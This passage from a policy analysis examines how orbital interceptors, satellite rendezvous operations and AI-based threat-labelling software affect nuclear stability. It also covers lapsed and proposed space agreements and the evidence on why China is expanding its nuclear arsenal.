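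A rival also has cheaper options than buying more missiles. If it shortened a missile's burn from 170 seconds to 120, the interceptor's reach would fall from 400 km to 200 km and the number of satellites would have to quadruple again. Software that calculated a fast-burning missile's trajectory ten seconds sooner would cut the number of satellites needed by about 17 per cent. Interceptors could also launch before the calculation was finished and correct their course later, but more of them would be fired at harmless rockets. The rival could practise firing in one salvo, launch decoy rockets, or attack the satellites overhead to open a gap for a few minutes. Stein and colleagues judge that Russia and China could easily obtain highly effective countermeasures. Some of these would also have to survive the first strike, and an attacker would know to look for them.

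Every interceptor would also run much the same software, which could fail against every missile at once, just as a program that searches for launchers could miss all of them. The 39 per cent chance of escaping unharmed in the earlier example assumed that each interception succeeds or fails independently, and an attacker would find that assumption the hardest to check.

Cheap interceptors would not give the United States a disarming strike against Russia or China as long as their submarines can hide and most of their launchers can escape. The panel thought that such a system would take a decade or more to build, and rivals would see every launch. A rival planner who can count 78,000 satellites but cannot measure how often their interceptors hit may still assume a high hit rate.

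North Korea's second-strike force is less secure. The American Defense Intelligence Agency expects the country to have about 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035. If a first strike destroyed 40 of them, the remaining ten would equal the salvo for which CBO sized its orbital layer, at today's prices and without AI-assisted manufacturing. North Korea could respond by hiding its missiles better or by preparing to fire all of them at the first sign of attack.

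## Satellites that approach or attack other satellites

American officials worried about the Shiyan-33 test because a satellite that can hit a missile in flight can probably hit another satellite too. An attack on command satellites could cut off every surviving missile from launch orders at once, but armies also have ordinary reasons to attack satellites, because their enemies use them to navigate, aim and communicate. A government that sees a foreign satellite closing on one of its own has to work out which kind of attack may be coming, and governments increasingly use software to help them do this.

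### Satellites that serve two kinds of war

Entanglement is the use of the same systems for nuclear and conventional missions, so that an attack on one mission also affects the other. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment set out the problem in 2018, and *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space* (Raju 2025) builds on his work.

The United States sends its best-protected messages through six satellites in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km above the equator, where they stay over the same spot on Earth. These satellites carry orders to nuclear forces, but they also serve ships and army units in a conventional war. The missile-warning satellites would detect a nuclear attack, but they would also detect conventional missiles that China might fire at American bases in a war over Taiwan, which would help missile defences to aim. A Chinese commander would therefore have a good reason to blind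 the warning satellites even in a conventional war.

Acton described three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear war even if China did not want one. Washington might mistake the attack for the opening move of a nuclear strike. Washington might also expect China to use nuclear weapons later, and hit Chinese nuclear forces while US sensors and defences could still limit the damage. Or it might fear for its ability to retaliate and act before it lost control.

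The United States and Russia have both publicly linked attacks on satellites to possible nuclear use. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might bring a nuclear response. Raju reads Russia's November 2024 doctrine as leaving open a nuclear response to an attack on Russian warning radars and satellites.

The U.S. Space Force is developing separate satellites for nuclear messages and tactical traffic. This would reduce the danger to nuclear communications, because an enemy fighting a conventional war could leave the nuclear satellites untouched. But the enemy would have to believe what the United States said about which satellites were which, and an enemy that wanted to cut off nuclear orders would know which ones to attack.

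### How one satellite reaches another

In geostationary orbit, approaching another satellite is slow and takes little fuel. A satellite that drops 50 km below the others circles the Earth slightly faster and drifts past them at about 470 km a day. Dropping that far requires a change in speed of about two metres per second, compared with about 50 metres per second a year for holding position.

The United States, Russia and China all use this method. American inspector satellites patrol the belt, and Russia's Luch satellite spent years moving along it and parking beside other countries' satellites. According to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), a panel transcript, former CSIS fellow Madeleine Chang studied ten years of Chinese behaviour there and found that 85 per cent of the satellites stayed put. Some of the others stopped beside particular satellites, and some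 drifted along the belt without stopping.

In early 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of the belt. From June 2025 it repeatedly met another Chinese satellite, Shijian-25, apparently to refuel, which nobody had done at that height before. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation told the panel that one burn used about six years' worth of fuel, and that China never explained the operation. A satellite that can tow a dead satellite could also tow a live one, and the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military raised concerns about both Shijian satellites, according to SatNews (2025). But *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) distinguishes such operations from tests of orbital weapons, because robots that inspect and service satellites also have civil uses.

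Satellites in low orbit fly in planes tilted at different angles, and two satellites in different planes can pass each other at more than ten kilometres a second. Turning a satellite's plane by one degree requires a velocity change of about 130 metres per second. Clayton Swope of CSIS therefore thinks that matching another satellite's plane is more alarming than passing close to it, because ordinary satellites have no reason to use the fuel. Swope said that in May 2026, four of five satellites that Russia had launched the month before moved into the plane of a radar satellite belonging to ICEYE, which supplies Ukraine with images. The Russian satellites may have been there to interfere with its radar. Swope found it hard to see the move as anything but a threat, but allowed that Russia might be experimenting.

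China has also practised close manoeuvres in low orbit. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *China's SJ-6 Satellites* describes a demonstration, usually involving three satellites, that lasted almost ten months and ended around January 2025. General Guetlein called such exercises "dogfighting". Samson objects to the word because satellites circle one another rather than chase like aircraft, and because it implies a wartime purpose that nobody outside China can confirm.

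Public knowledge of these operations is lopsided because much of it comes from the American government and American tracking companies, which Samson says are happy to discuss Russian and Chinese manoeuvres but say little about American ones.

### How software detects and labels an approach

Tracking services have long published each satellite's orbit as two lines of numbers, which predict its position well if it coasts. Swope compared relying on them to seeing an aircraft leave the airport and assuming it would fly in a straight line for an hour. More than 15,000 satellites are active and many can manoeuvre, so people cannot check every deviation by hand. Software compares each new sighting with the predicted position, estimates the size of the engine burn if they differ, and calculates where the satellite will go next. Defense-Aerospace's *Chinese Shijian-25 and -21 Satellites Execute Close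 GEO Rendezvous for Refueling Test* reports that small telescopes linked to machine-learning trackers now reveal manoeuvres that only intelligence agencies used to know about. Industry sources said at least five companies had plotted one meeting of the two satellites within ten minutes.

Working out why a satellite moved is much harder. No state has ever physically destroyed another state's satellite, so software has no real attack to learn from, just as missile-warning software has no real nuclear attack to learn from. Software that judges satellite movements has to learn from manoeuvres that analysts have found suspicious. If nearly all of those examples are Russian and Chinese, a program may learn to treat nationality as a sign of hostility, because its examples don't show American satellites doing the same thing.

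As with missile warnings, most alarms would be false because real attacks are rare. If one of 500 unannounced approaches in a year were preparation for an attack, a program that mislabelled 5 per cent of the harmless ones as hostile would raise about 25 false alarms.

### Satellites that manoeuvre without orders

Onboard software matters most in low orbit, where a ground station can contact a satellite for only about ten minutes at a time. SpaceX's Starlink satellites already maneuver by themselves to avoid possible collisions, and did so more than 100,000 times in the first half of 2025. Satellites that dock with each other also need software that backs them away at once if a sensor gives a strange reading.

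An enemy can learn how a satellite's evasion software reacts. If the satellite always moves when another comes within 20 km, a rival can push it out of position by approaching it. Five dodges that each change its velocity by ten metres per second use up a year's fuel. Samson told the CSIS panel that four countries now have policies to look into "bodyguard" satellites. However, a bodyguard also has to fly close to other satellites, and a rival's software will detect this.

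### One approach, followed from both sides

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space* (2020), by Hayden, Abel and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, examines how such software could affect a confrontation. Sandia designs parts of American nuclear weapons. In one case, a satellite from Country A follows a national-security satellite of Country B, with no immediate threat. Suppose that A is China and B is the United States, and that the satellites meet in geostationary orbit during a crisis over Taiwan.

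In a hypothetical case, a Chinese commander wants to know whether China could jam an American communications satellite that serves the US Navy. The commander sends an inspection satellite from 1,400 km away, which can get there in three days by changing its speed by two metres per second. The commander could announce the approach but prefers not to reveal an interest in the American satellite, and may not know, or may not be thinking about the fact, that it also carries nuclear orders.

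American software detects the burn within hours and predicts that the inspector will come within 20 km of a nuclear command satellite. From there, at ten metres per second, it could reach the satellite in about half an hour. The software compares the movement with past cases and reports with 90 per cent confidence that the approach is hostile. It has good evidence that the inspector could do harm, but little evidence about whether its operators intend harm or, if they do, whether they are preparing for a conventional war or a nuclear one. An officer who then tells the president that the approach is hostile is in effect presenting all of these questions as settled.

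The Americans could telephone Beijing, wait, or move the satellite. Moving it seems the mildest option that would protect it, but the new path leads towards one of China's few missile-warning satellites. Chinese software then reports the American satellite's approach as hostile. To Chinese leaders, the United States appears to be protecting its nuclear communications and preparing to blind China's warning system, as a government might before a first strike. A cautious leadership would send its missile launchers out of their garrisons, and American satellites would detect that too.

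Neither program malfunctioned, and three days was enough time for a telephone call. The label made the call less likely, because officials who believe an approach is hostile have little reason to ask for an innocent explanation. A more useful program would report the satellite's path, what it could do on arrival, and how often similar approaches had ended harmlessly, and let people judge the satellite's intentions.

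Hayden and colleagues varied three properties of B's software. Performance is how accurately and quickly it identifies a threat. Vulnerability is how easily an enemy can fool it, for instance with false data. Explainability is whether people can learn why it reached its conclusion.

| B's software | What happens | Deterrence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, hard to fool, explainable | B moves slightly, A's satellite continues on its course, and the encounter ends | Stronger | Less likely |
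| Accurate, easy to fool, not explainable | A's false data hides the pursuit until commercial trackers expose it; B's evasion brings it near another of A's satellites, and A raises its alert level | Weaker | More likely |
| Less accurate, easy to fool, explainable | B again learns of the pursuit late, but explains its evasion | Weaker | Less likely |
| Accurate, hard to fool, not explainable | B evades twice, and the second move brings it near another of A's satellites; A stops following but raises its alert level | Stronger | More likely |

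The last row should worry engineers most. The software does well by the usual technical measures and protects the satellite, but it makes the crisis worse because A cannot tell what the evasion was for. Only the first combination improves both outcomes, and in 2020 Hayden and colleagues thought it was not technically feasible.

These results are informed guesses, because Hayden and colleagues reasoned from their own diagram of causes and effects and did not run a simulation. The diagram also covers only B's decisions. The explainability problem has changed since then. Language models can now write a plausible explanation for almost any output, but it may not be the real reason for that output. Explaining a manoeuvre to a rival is harder still, because a convincing explanation may reveal what one's own sensors can detect.

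### What makes an act in space look escalatory

Raju, at SIPRI, proposes judging an attack by its target, the capability used, its effects on the targeted state's system, and its consequences for civilians and the environment. Any attack on a nuclear command satellite would be extremely escalatory, and an unannounced approach to one might be too. Destroying a satellite by collision would be an unprecedented use of force, and the debris would endanger every other satellite nearby. Jamming and cyberattacks may look milder, but the victim cannot know how long they will last.

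The cyberattack on Viasat shows why the parameters need to be considered together. As Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers broke into the American company's network and wiped the memory of tens of thousands of modems on the ground, while the satellite kept working. Ukrainian forces lost service, as did customers in several other countries, and the operator of thousands of German wind turbines lost remote contact with them. Several governments blamed Russia. The table applies Raju's parameters to this attack and to three acts that have not happened in war.

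| Act | Target | Capability | Effects | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat attack, 2022 | Commercial network used by Ukraine's army | Cyberattack | Modems lost, satellite unharmed | Civilians cut off in several countries |
| Unannounced approach | Nuclear command satellite | No weapon used | None yet | None yet |
| Destruction by missile | Reconnaissance satellite | Physical attack, without precedent | Permanent loss | Debris threatens other users |
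| Nuclear explosion in low orbit | Every satellite in the region | Treaties forbid it | Permanent losses | Worldwide |

The approach has done no damage, but in a crisis it could be more dangerous than the Viasat attack because of its target. Raju does not explain how to weigh one parameter against another, and says that the political setting matters as much as the act. The parameters also depend on the attacker knowing what the target does, which entanglement makes doubtful.

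### Starlink and the case for thousands of satellites

Starlink became central to Ukraine's defence soon after the Viasat attack. By mid-2022 Ukraine had more than 20,000 terminals, which its forces used to coordinate drones and send live video to artillery crews. Russia jammed the system and launched cyberattacks on it, but SpaceX often updated the software within hours, and most interruptions were local and brief.

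Ukraine's experience supports the argument that large constellations improve stability by giving an enemy less reason to strike first. The case for striking first is strong when the other side depends on a few satellites. An attacker with 50 anti-satellite weapons that never missed would have about five for each of the ten or so American warning satellites in high orbit. Against a constellation of 8,000, the same 50 weapons would destroy 0.6 per cent of the satellites, and two or three rocket launches could replace them. The attacker would gain almost nothing, and the debris would threaten its own satellites.

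Two countries that both depend heavily on space should have little reason to attack first. The United States and China may increasingly fit this description. SatNews reports that China had launched about 90 satellites for its G60 communications network by mid-2025 and plans about 13,000.

The argument weakens when one side depends on satellites much less than the other. Russia has fought in Ukraine largely with radio and cable links on the ground, massed artillery and missiles with pre-programmed routes. North Korea needs satellites even less. If such a state wanted to deprive the United States of a large satellite constellation, it would have no moderate way to do so. That could push it towards a nuclear explosion in orbit, the one weapon that could certainly disable thousands of satellites.

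Other evidence suggests large constellations are less robust than this implies. In January 2026 Iran fed false navigation signals to Starlink terminals and cut off Iranian users until SpaceX found a fix, Samson told the panel. In July 2025 a fault in SpaceX's network software shut Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front. Thousands of satellites that run the same software can fail together, so a state without nuclear weapons in orbit may look for a way to cause such a failure. The United States is also looking for non-nuclear options, and General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, named countering large constellations in low orbit as one of his top two priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint force needs kinetic and non-kinetic weapons for space war* (2026).

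The war in Ukraine is also an imperfect test because Starlink belongs to an American company, and Russia may have left its satellites alone because it feared the American response rather than because attacking them was pointless. Private ownership also makes access to the service less certain. In 2023 SpaceX's president said that the company would stop Ukraine using Starlink to control drones, though the service continued, and Elon Musk said that SpaceX had refused to extend coverage to Sevastopol for an attack. Ukraine has also accused Russian troops of using illicitly obtained Starlink terminals.

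Large constellations in low orbit do not protect the few command satellites in geostationary orbit. If the United States moves nuclear warning and communications into low orbit, they will be harder to destroy, but hundreds of satellites will then serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy that jammed the network to stop a drone could accidentally disrupt nuclear warning.

### What is known about a Russian nuclear weapon for space

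In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. American officials have described the weapon as nuclear and linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022. Russia says the satellite tests equipment in high radiation. Mallory Stewart, who helped write the Sandia paper and by 2024 was a senior State Department official, replied that the radiation in its unusual orbit was too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described.

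This evidence supports suspicion of a development programme, but there is no public evidence that Russia has put a nuclear warhead in orbit. SWP (2025), a German research institute, wrote that Russian and Chinese anti-satellite weapons had so far been conventional. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) goes further, describing the development and testing of nuclear-armed satellites as part of Russian thinking about denying low orbit to everyone in a nuclear conflict. A satellite can test an orbit, electronics or a release mechanism without carrying a warhead.

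The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids exploding them there. Vladimir Putin has said that Russia opposes nuclear weapons in space, but in April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban. China abstained.

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 km above the Pacific. The explosion released fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped, and over the following months the radiation disabled about a third of the satellites in low orbit. If a nuclear weapon were used against satellites, those close to the explosion would fail at once and others over weeks or months, so it would be a clumsy way to blind an enemy just before a missile strike. The hardened American command satellites, in much higher orbits, would probably survive.

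The weapon would be better suited to destroying the new American systems in low orbit, including the radar satellites that may one day follow Russian launchers and the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, so Moscow could present it as protection for its own ability to retaliate. It would also destroy Russian reconnaissance satellites, damage China's growing fleet and endanger astronauts from several countries, including Russia. Russia is therefore unlikely to use it except in a war that was already nuclear or close to it, but a threat to use it could still influence American decisions.

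AI could do little to help determine whether a satellite carries a nuclear warhead. Software can compare the satellite's orbit and manoeuvres with those of known types, but a warhead would not change either one recognisably. An inspector satellite with a radiation detector would probably have to come very close, and the owner could mistake its approach for an attack on a nuclear weapon.

### The American announcement of September 2026

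On 14 September 2026, US Air Force Secretary Meink said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend its forces, which officials had never openly said before. *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Meink called the wording "well thought out" but would not say what the weapons were, when the United States had launched them or whether it had tested them. They could be jammers that cause no lasting damage.

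The next day General Schiess, the head of the Space Force, said that they could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks". Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the Pentagon might use them against satellites that help an enemy aim, as well as to protect its own. As an example, the article cites a CNN report that Russia supplied Iran with satellite intelligence before a missile attack on 27 March, which wounded 12 Americans at a base in Saudi Arabia and destroyed a radar aircraft. Disabling the satellites behind that attack would have meant striking a nuclear power that was not a declared party to the war.

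AI makes imaging satellites more tempting targets. Kari Bingen, who heads the CSIS space programme, told the panel in May that a Chinese company, MizarVision, was combining satellite images with AI in ways that could help an enemy target American forces. She said American commanders, who would never let enemy aircraft fly freely over a battlefield, were starting to ask why they should let enemy satellites do so.

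Richard Palmer of US Space Command called the announcement fundamental to deterrence, according to The Straits Times' *US orbital weapons acknowledgement a "landmark" move, US Space Command official says*. The argument is that an enemy will hesitate to attack American satellites if it expects to lose its own. MundoNow's *US Confirms Space Weapons Deployment as China and Russia Respond* (2026) reports that Samson thought the disclosure might make adversaries think twice but warned that it could also be destabilising. China's foreign ministry urged Washington to stop preparing for war in space, and the Kremlin said space should be free of weapons.

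Meink's silence about the details keeps rivals from designing countermeasures, but it also leaves Chinese planners unable to rule out that the weapons can reach their warning satellites, on which any launch on warning would depend. If the weapons could not reach geostationary orbit, saying so would have reduced that fear with little military disadvantage.

### Lapsed rules and proposed ones

Under New START, Russia and the United States promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", mainly the satellites that count missiles. Washington and Moscow had made this promise in one treaty after another since 1972. It lapsed when New START expired in February 2026, along with a ban on concealment that would hinder verification, so no treaty now bars Russia from hiding its launchers from American satellites. Even while it lasted, the promise protected satellites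 only in their role of checking the treaty, and China was never a party to it.

A 1971 agreement with no expiry date requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other of signs of interference with their warning systems if those signs could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement would help only if officials used it before acting on a label assigned by software.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests with missiles launched from the ground. A UN resolution later urged all states to do the same, with 155 voting for it and China and Russia voting against. Neither the promise nor the resolution covers a weapon already in orbit. Swope pointed out that testing an orbital interceptor might create debris without technically breaking the American promise.

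Acton, MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi proposed in 2021 that China, Russia and the United States keep their satellites a minimum distance from one another's in high orbits. Compliance would depend on a satellite's position, which tracking software can determine well and commercial companies can check, rather than on its operator's intentions. At a closing speed of ten metres per second, a 50 km keep-out zone gives 83 minutes of warning and a 500 km zone almost 14 hours. At 100 metres per second, the warning falls to eight minutes and 83 minutes respectively.

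Large zones would be hard to fit into the geostationary belt, which is about 265,000 km round and holds roughly 600 working satellites. The average gap is about 440 km, and operators often keep several satellites in a slot some 70 km wide. The agreement would have to exempt existing neighbours and satellites drifting past to a new position. Jammers and lasers can also work from outside a zone. The United States would have to give up close inspections of Russian and Chinese satellites, which it uses to learn what those satellites can do.

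Raju recommends limits on attacks against satellites of high strategic value, which would require states to agree on which ones those are. Swope doubted that Washington would accept such a list, because it might imply that attacking everything else was permitted. Swope also doubted that the Pentagon would want to promise to leave certain Chinese satellites alone in a war. Samson answered that the old treaties had already placed some satellites off limits, and that the American and Soviet navies had agreed in 1972 on how to behave near each other at sea. Entanglement makes a list harder to negotiate, because China would be promising to spare satellites that also direct American conventional forces. The United States could make the offer more acceptable by first moving its conventional forces' communications off those satellites.

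Fixed zones would be unworkable in low orbit, where satellites constantly cross one another's paths. They also would not have covered the Russian satellites that lined up with ICEYE's in May, because satellites can share an orbital plane while staying thousands of kilometres apart.

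## How China and Russia have responded

Few rules now protect satellites or limit what they may do, so China and Russia have had to preserve their own ability to retaliate. The weapons they build are better evidence of their fears than their officials' statements, because weapons cost far more to produce. This evidence is still imperfect, because one weapon can be a response to several fears and governments also buy weapons for reasons unrelated to survival.

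### China's arsenal in 2026

In 2019 China had about 290 nuclear warheads, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), a study of Chinese-language sources. It now has about 620. Growth slowed to about 20 warheads in 2025, but the Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. Reaching 1,000 by then would require adding 76 to 95 warheads a year, four or five times as many as in 2025.

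The table compares the Pentagon's recent assessments with independent ones. Most of the independent figures come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), who track nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists using official documents and commercial satellite images.

| | Pentagon | Independent estimates, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Low 600s through 2024 | About 620 |
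| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 550 | 475 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 400 | Enough for just over 300 launchers |
| New desert silos that hold missiles | More than 100 of 320 | No widespread loading seen |
| Missile-warning satellites | Probably five | No separate estimate |

The main disagreement is over how many of China's new missile silos are loaded. Kristensen and colleagues saw no missile loading on any significant scale in satellite images from several companies, but they can match the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications.

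China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, so even a silo that holds a missile probably has no warhead. Kristensen and colleagues think Xi Jinping is unlikely to hand over warheads in normal times because he has purged senior officers, including the leaders of the Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles.

China has six missile submarines with 12 missiles each. It is refitting them with the JL-3, which has a range of about 10,000 km according to Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India*. Seattle is about 8,600 km from the shallow Bohai Sea in the north, so a crew could fire at it from there without passing the American and Japanese sonar in the Miyako Strait. Seattle is out of range from the submarines' base on Hainan, beside the deeper South China Sea, which is about 11,000 km away. Chinese crews therefore have to choose between hiding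 well in deeper water and being within range of the United States.

### What the new silos protect against

China began building three silo fields in its northern deserts in 2020, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also increasing its silos for the older DF-5 missile from 18 to 48. Anyone with satellite images can count silos, so China may be building them because it doubts that hiding its missiles will keep working and wants to have too many targets for an attacker to destroy.

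China's 320 new silos stand about three kilometres apart, so an attacker has to aim at each one separately. Firing two warheads at each silo would use 640, more than a third of those the United States deploys. If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, about 13 silos would survive.

Empty silos also help the defender. If only 100 contain missiles and the attacker cannot tell which, it still has to use 640 warheads to destroy those 100 missiles. Software that checked every silo on every satellite pass would be an obvious way to tell full silos from empty ones, so AI could matter even for targets whose positions are known. The defender can cheaply interfere with this search. In April and May 2024, crews put covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to repair faulty lids, but covers could also hide whether a silo is full.

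The location of the fields suggests that China also fears precise conventional weapons. Kristensen and colleagues note that the fields lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other intercontinental missile bases, beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. A conventional attack on its nuclear forces would be especially awkward for China because it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders would have to accept the loss of part of their deterrent or break the promise. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons in that case.

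China's fear of interceptors has shaped its missiles. About two-thirds of its DF-5s probably carry several warheads each, and the newer DF-41 can carry up to three. In 2021 China also tested a glider that flew about 40,000 km around the world before descending. Raju and Wan explain that such a system could avoid the radars that watch the usual missile routes, though Chinese officials said they had tested a reusable spacecraft. These changes don't make launchers harder to find, and putting several warheads on one missile makes its silo a more attractive target.

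The survival model from the first section can show how much each fear adds. Suppose Chinese planners want 40 warheads to reach the United States after an American first strike, and each missile carries one warhead.

| What the planners expect | Missiles needed |
|---|---|
| The attacker finds half the missiles and destroys 80% of those; no defence | 67 |
| Same, but two warheads per target destroy 96% | 77 |
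| Same as the first case, but a defence stops 30% of the missiles launched | 95 |
| Same as the first case, but the attacker finds 90% | 143 |
| All three improvements together | 420 |

The percentages are invented, as before, but the pattern would hold for other values. If only one factor changes, better detection increases the requirement most. If all three change, the requirement grows more than sixfold, because accurate weapons are most useful against missiles that the attacker has already found. A planner who fears all three changes together may therefore build a far larger force than any one American programme seems to justify.

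AI is unlikely to have started China's nuclear build-up. Zhang finds that Chinese leaders settled the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. That was before the Pentagon began Maven, and long before the new American reconnaissance constellation or Golden Dome. Chinese leaders were already worried about American missile defences and weapons that could hit their nuclear forces. AI could still affect how far the expansion goes, and Zhang expects the force's final size to depend heavily on what Washington builds.

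### Preparing to launch before the warheads land

China's new force seems designed to fire quickly. The Pentagon translates the Chinese term for this capability as "early warning counterstrike" and treats it as similar to launch on warning. Satellites would detect an attack first, ground radars would check the warning, and solid-fuelled missiles could leave their silos within minutes. Korda observes that checking satellite warnings against radar resembles American and Russian practice.

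Chinese exercises offer similar evidence. In November 2021, officers running a drill told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. Instead of following the usual procedure and driving away, its commander ordered a launch on the spot. It is unclear from public accounts whether the unit had a nuclear role. In December 2024, according to the Pentagon, the Chinese military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. Firing in a salvo helps missiles escape an incoming attack and overwhelm interceptors, so the drill could reflect concern about either threat.

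Kristensen and colleagues doubt that China has formally changed its policy. In April 2026 China told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members that its forces keep a "moderate" level of alert, which leaders would raise under a nuclear threat. If so, its fast-firing missiles may only let it disperse its forces and retaliate promptly. The United States and Russia have long kept similar postures and call them stabilising.

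If China keeps its warheads in storage, it can launch on warning only after its leaders raise the alert and crews fit the warheads, so on most days a false alarm could not set off a launch. In a crisis, crews would move the warheads to the missiles. American satellites might detect this, and Washington would then have to decide whether China was protecting its force or preparing to use it. Chinese officers would also start relying on their warning system when false alarms are most likely.

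Construction at the silo fields may show whether this is changing. Hami has two underground sites, and workers have been tunnelling at Yumen since early 2025. Kristensen and colleagues think China could use such sites to store warheads. Moving warheads closer to the silos would shorten the time between an order and a launch, though it would not prove that crews had fitted them to missiles.

### What Chinese officials and researchers write

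China's official texts describe the expansion as no change in policy. Its white paper on arms control, which Liang (2026) dates to 27 November 2025, repeats the no-first-use promise and commits China to keeping its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". The government has never defined that minimum, and in the model above it rises from 67 missiles to 420 without any change in leaders' goals. China could therefore be sincere in saying its policy has not changed and still build a very large force.

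When reporters asked about the Pentagon's December 2025 report, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of seeking a "pretext for speeding up the upgrade of US nuclear power", The Edge Singapore reported. He did not discuss the silos.

Chinese researchers write much more openly about American AI. Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese civilian and military studies and published the results on 23 November 2026. The studies warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). World Journal's *紐時：美AI強權恐衝擊中核武戰略 解放軍核彈頭危險了* reports that Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing fears rapid strikes on weapons as they leave their hiding places or start to move.

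In the most quoted passage, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut American nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. According to World Journal, this scenario is hypothetical. It also concerns how fast the United States decides, not whether it can find targets.

Cutting Washington's decision time from 15 minutes to 90 seconds would roughly halve the area in which a moving launcher could be when a warhead landed. Suppose the launcher drives at 40 km/h and the missile needs 30 minutes to arrive. If Washington took 15 minutes to decide after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in about 2,800 square kilometres. With a 90-second decision, the area would be about 1,400. That is a real gain, but covering the smaller area in open country would still take about 20 warheads per launcher.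 A government planning a first strike could also decide days in advance, so minutes saved on the president's deliberation would matter most in a response to an attack or a false alarm.

Some Chinese researchers also worry about AI's mistakes. Two military institutes published an analysis this year of how AI could amplify false data, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The researchers also feared disruption throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. Other researchers are studying how AI could help the Rocket Force's ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past defences. In the survival model, this would lower the chance of interception but would not hide launchers.

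The review is good evidence of what Chinese specialists fear, but it does little to show that the fear is justified or that Xi shares it. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that Buckley's sources include no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers also have a reason to emphasize a rival's progress when they want funding for their own work. But they write mostly for colleagues, who gain little from propaganda, and the fear is reasonable for people who cannot measure American radar coverage.

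### Other explanations for China's build-up

Cunningham (2023) wrote in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* that nobody outside China knows why Beijing is modernising its arsenal so fast. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in China Books Review that many senior Chinese officials and experts are also uninformed about the government's nuclear strategy.

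Of the explanations for China's nuclear buildup, fear for its second-strike force has the advantage that scholars used it to make a prediction. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) said that American military advances might push China to enlarge its force or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. China has since enlarged its force and built much of what it needs to launch on warning. Other motives could also have produced a larger arsenal, so the explanations have to be compared on details.

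Zhao's own explanation is political. He thinks Chinese leaders came to believe that looking weak invited American assertiveness, and that they want to undermine Washington's confidence in its dominance. If he is right, China will keep building after its second strike is safe, even if America limits its missile defences. We would also expect China to show off its weapons, as it did at a parade in September 2025, when it displayed land-based, submarine and air-launched nuclear weapons together for the first time, with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un standing beside Xi. However, the government has barely acknowledged the silo fields, its most impressive construction project, and Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the expansion will bring parity with the United States. Even 1,500 warheads, the highest recent Pentagon projection for 2035, would be less than half the American stockpile.

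Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* argues that another of China's motives is to avoid American nuclear coercion, especially in a war over Taiwan. For such a war, China would need regional weapons as well as ones that can reach American cities. The growth of its DF-26 force is consistent with this. The missile has a range of about 4,000 km and can reach Guam, and the Pentagon's count of its launchers has risen from 18 in 2018 to 300 now. The Pentagon also believes that China is probably developing warheads of less than ten kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, which it would not need if it were concerned only with retaliating against American cities. The evidence is weaker than the launcher count suggests, though, because Kristensen and colleagues assign only about 100 warheads to the DF-26 force and think most of the missiles have conventional missions.

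A programme can also continue because it benefits the organisations that run it. Officers gain commands and factories gain orders, so no one wants to stop. Such a programme would produce waste that a careful planner would avoid, and China's has produced some. By the Pentagon's figures, China has 150 more launchers for intercontinental missiles than missiles, and corruption in procurement left some silos with lids that did not work properly. But empty silos also serve as decoys, and builders commonly finish silos before factories finish the missiles. Warhead production also slowed in 2024, which is evidence against this explanation unless the anti-corruption purge caused the delay.

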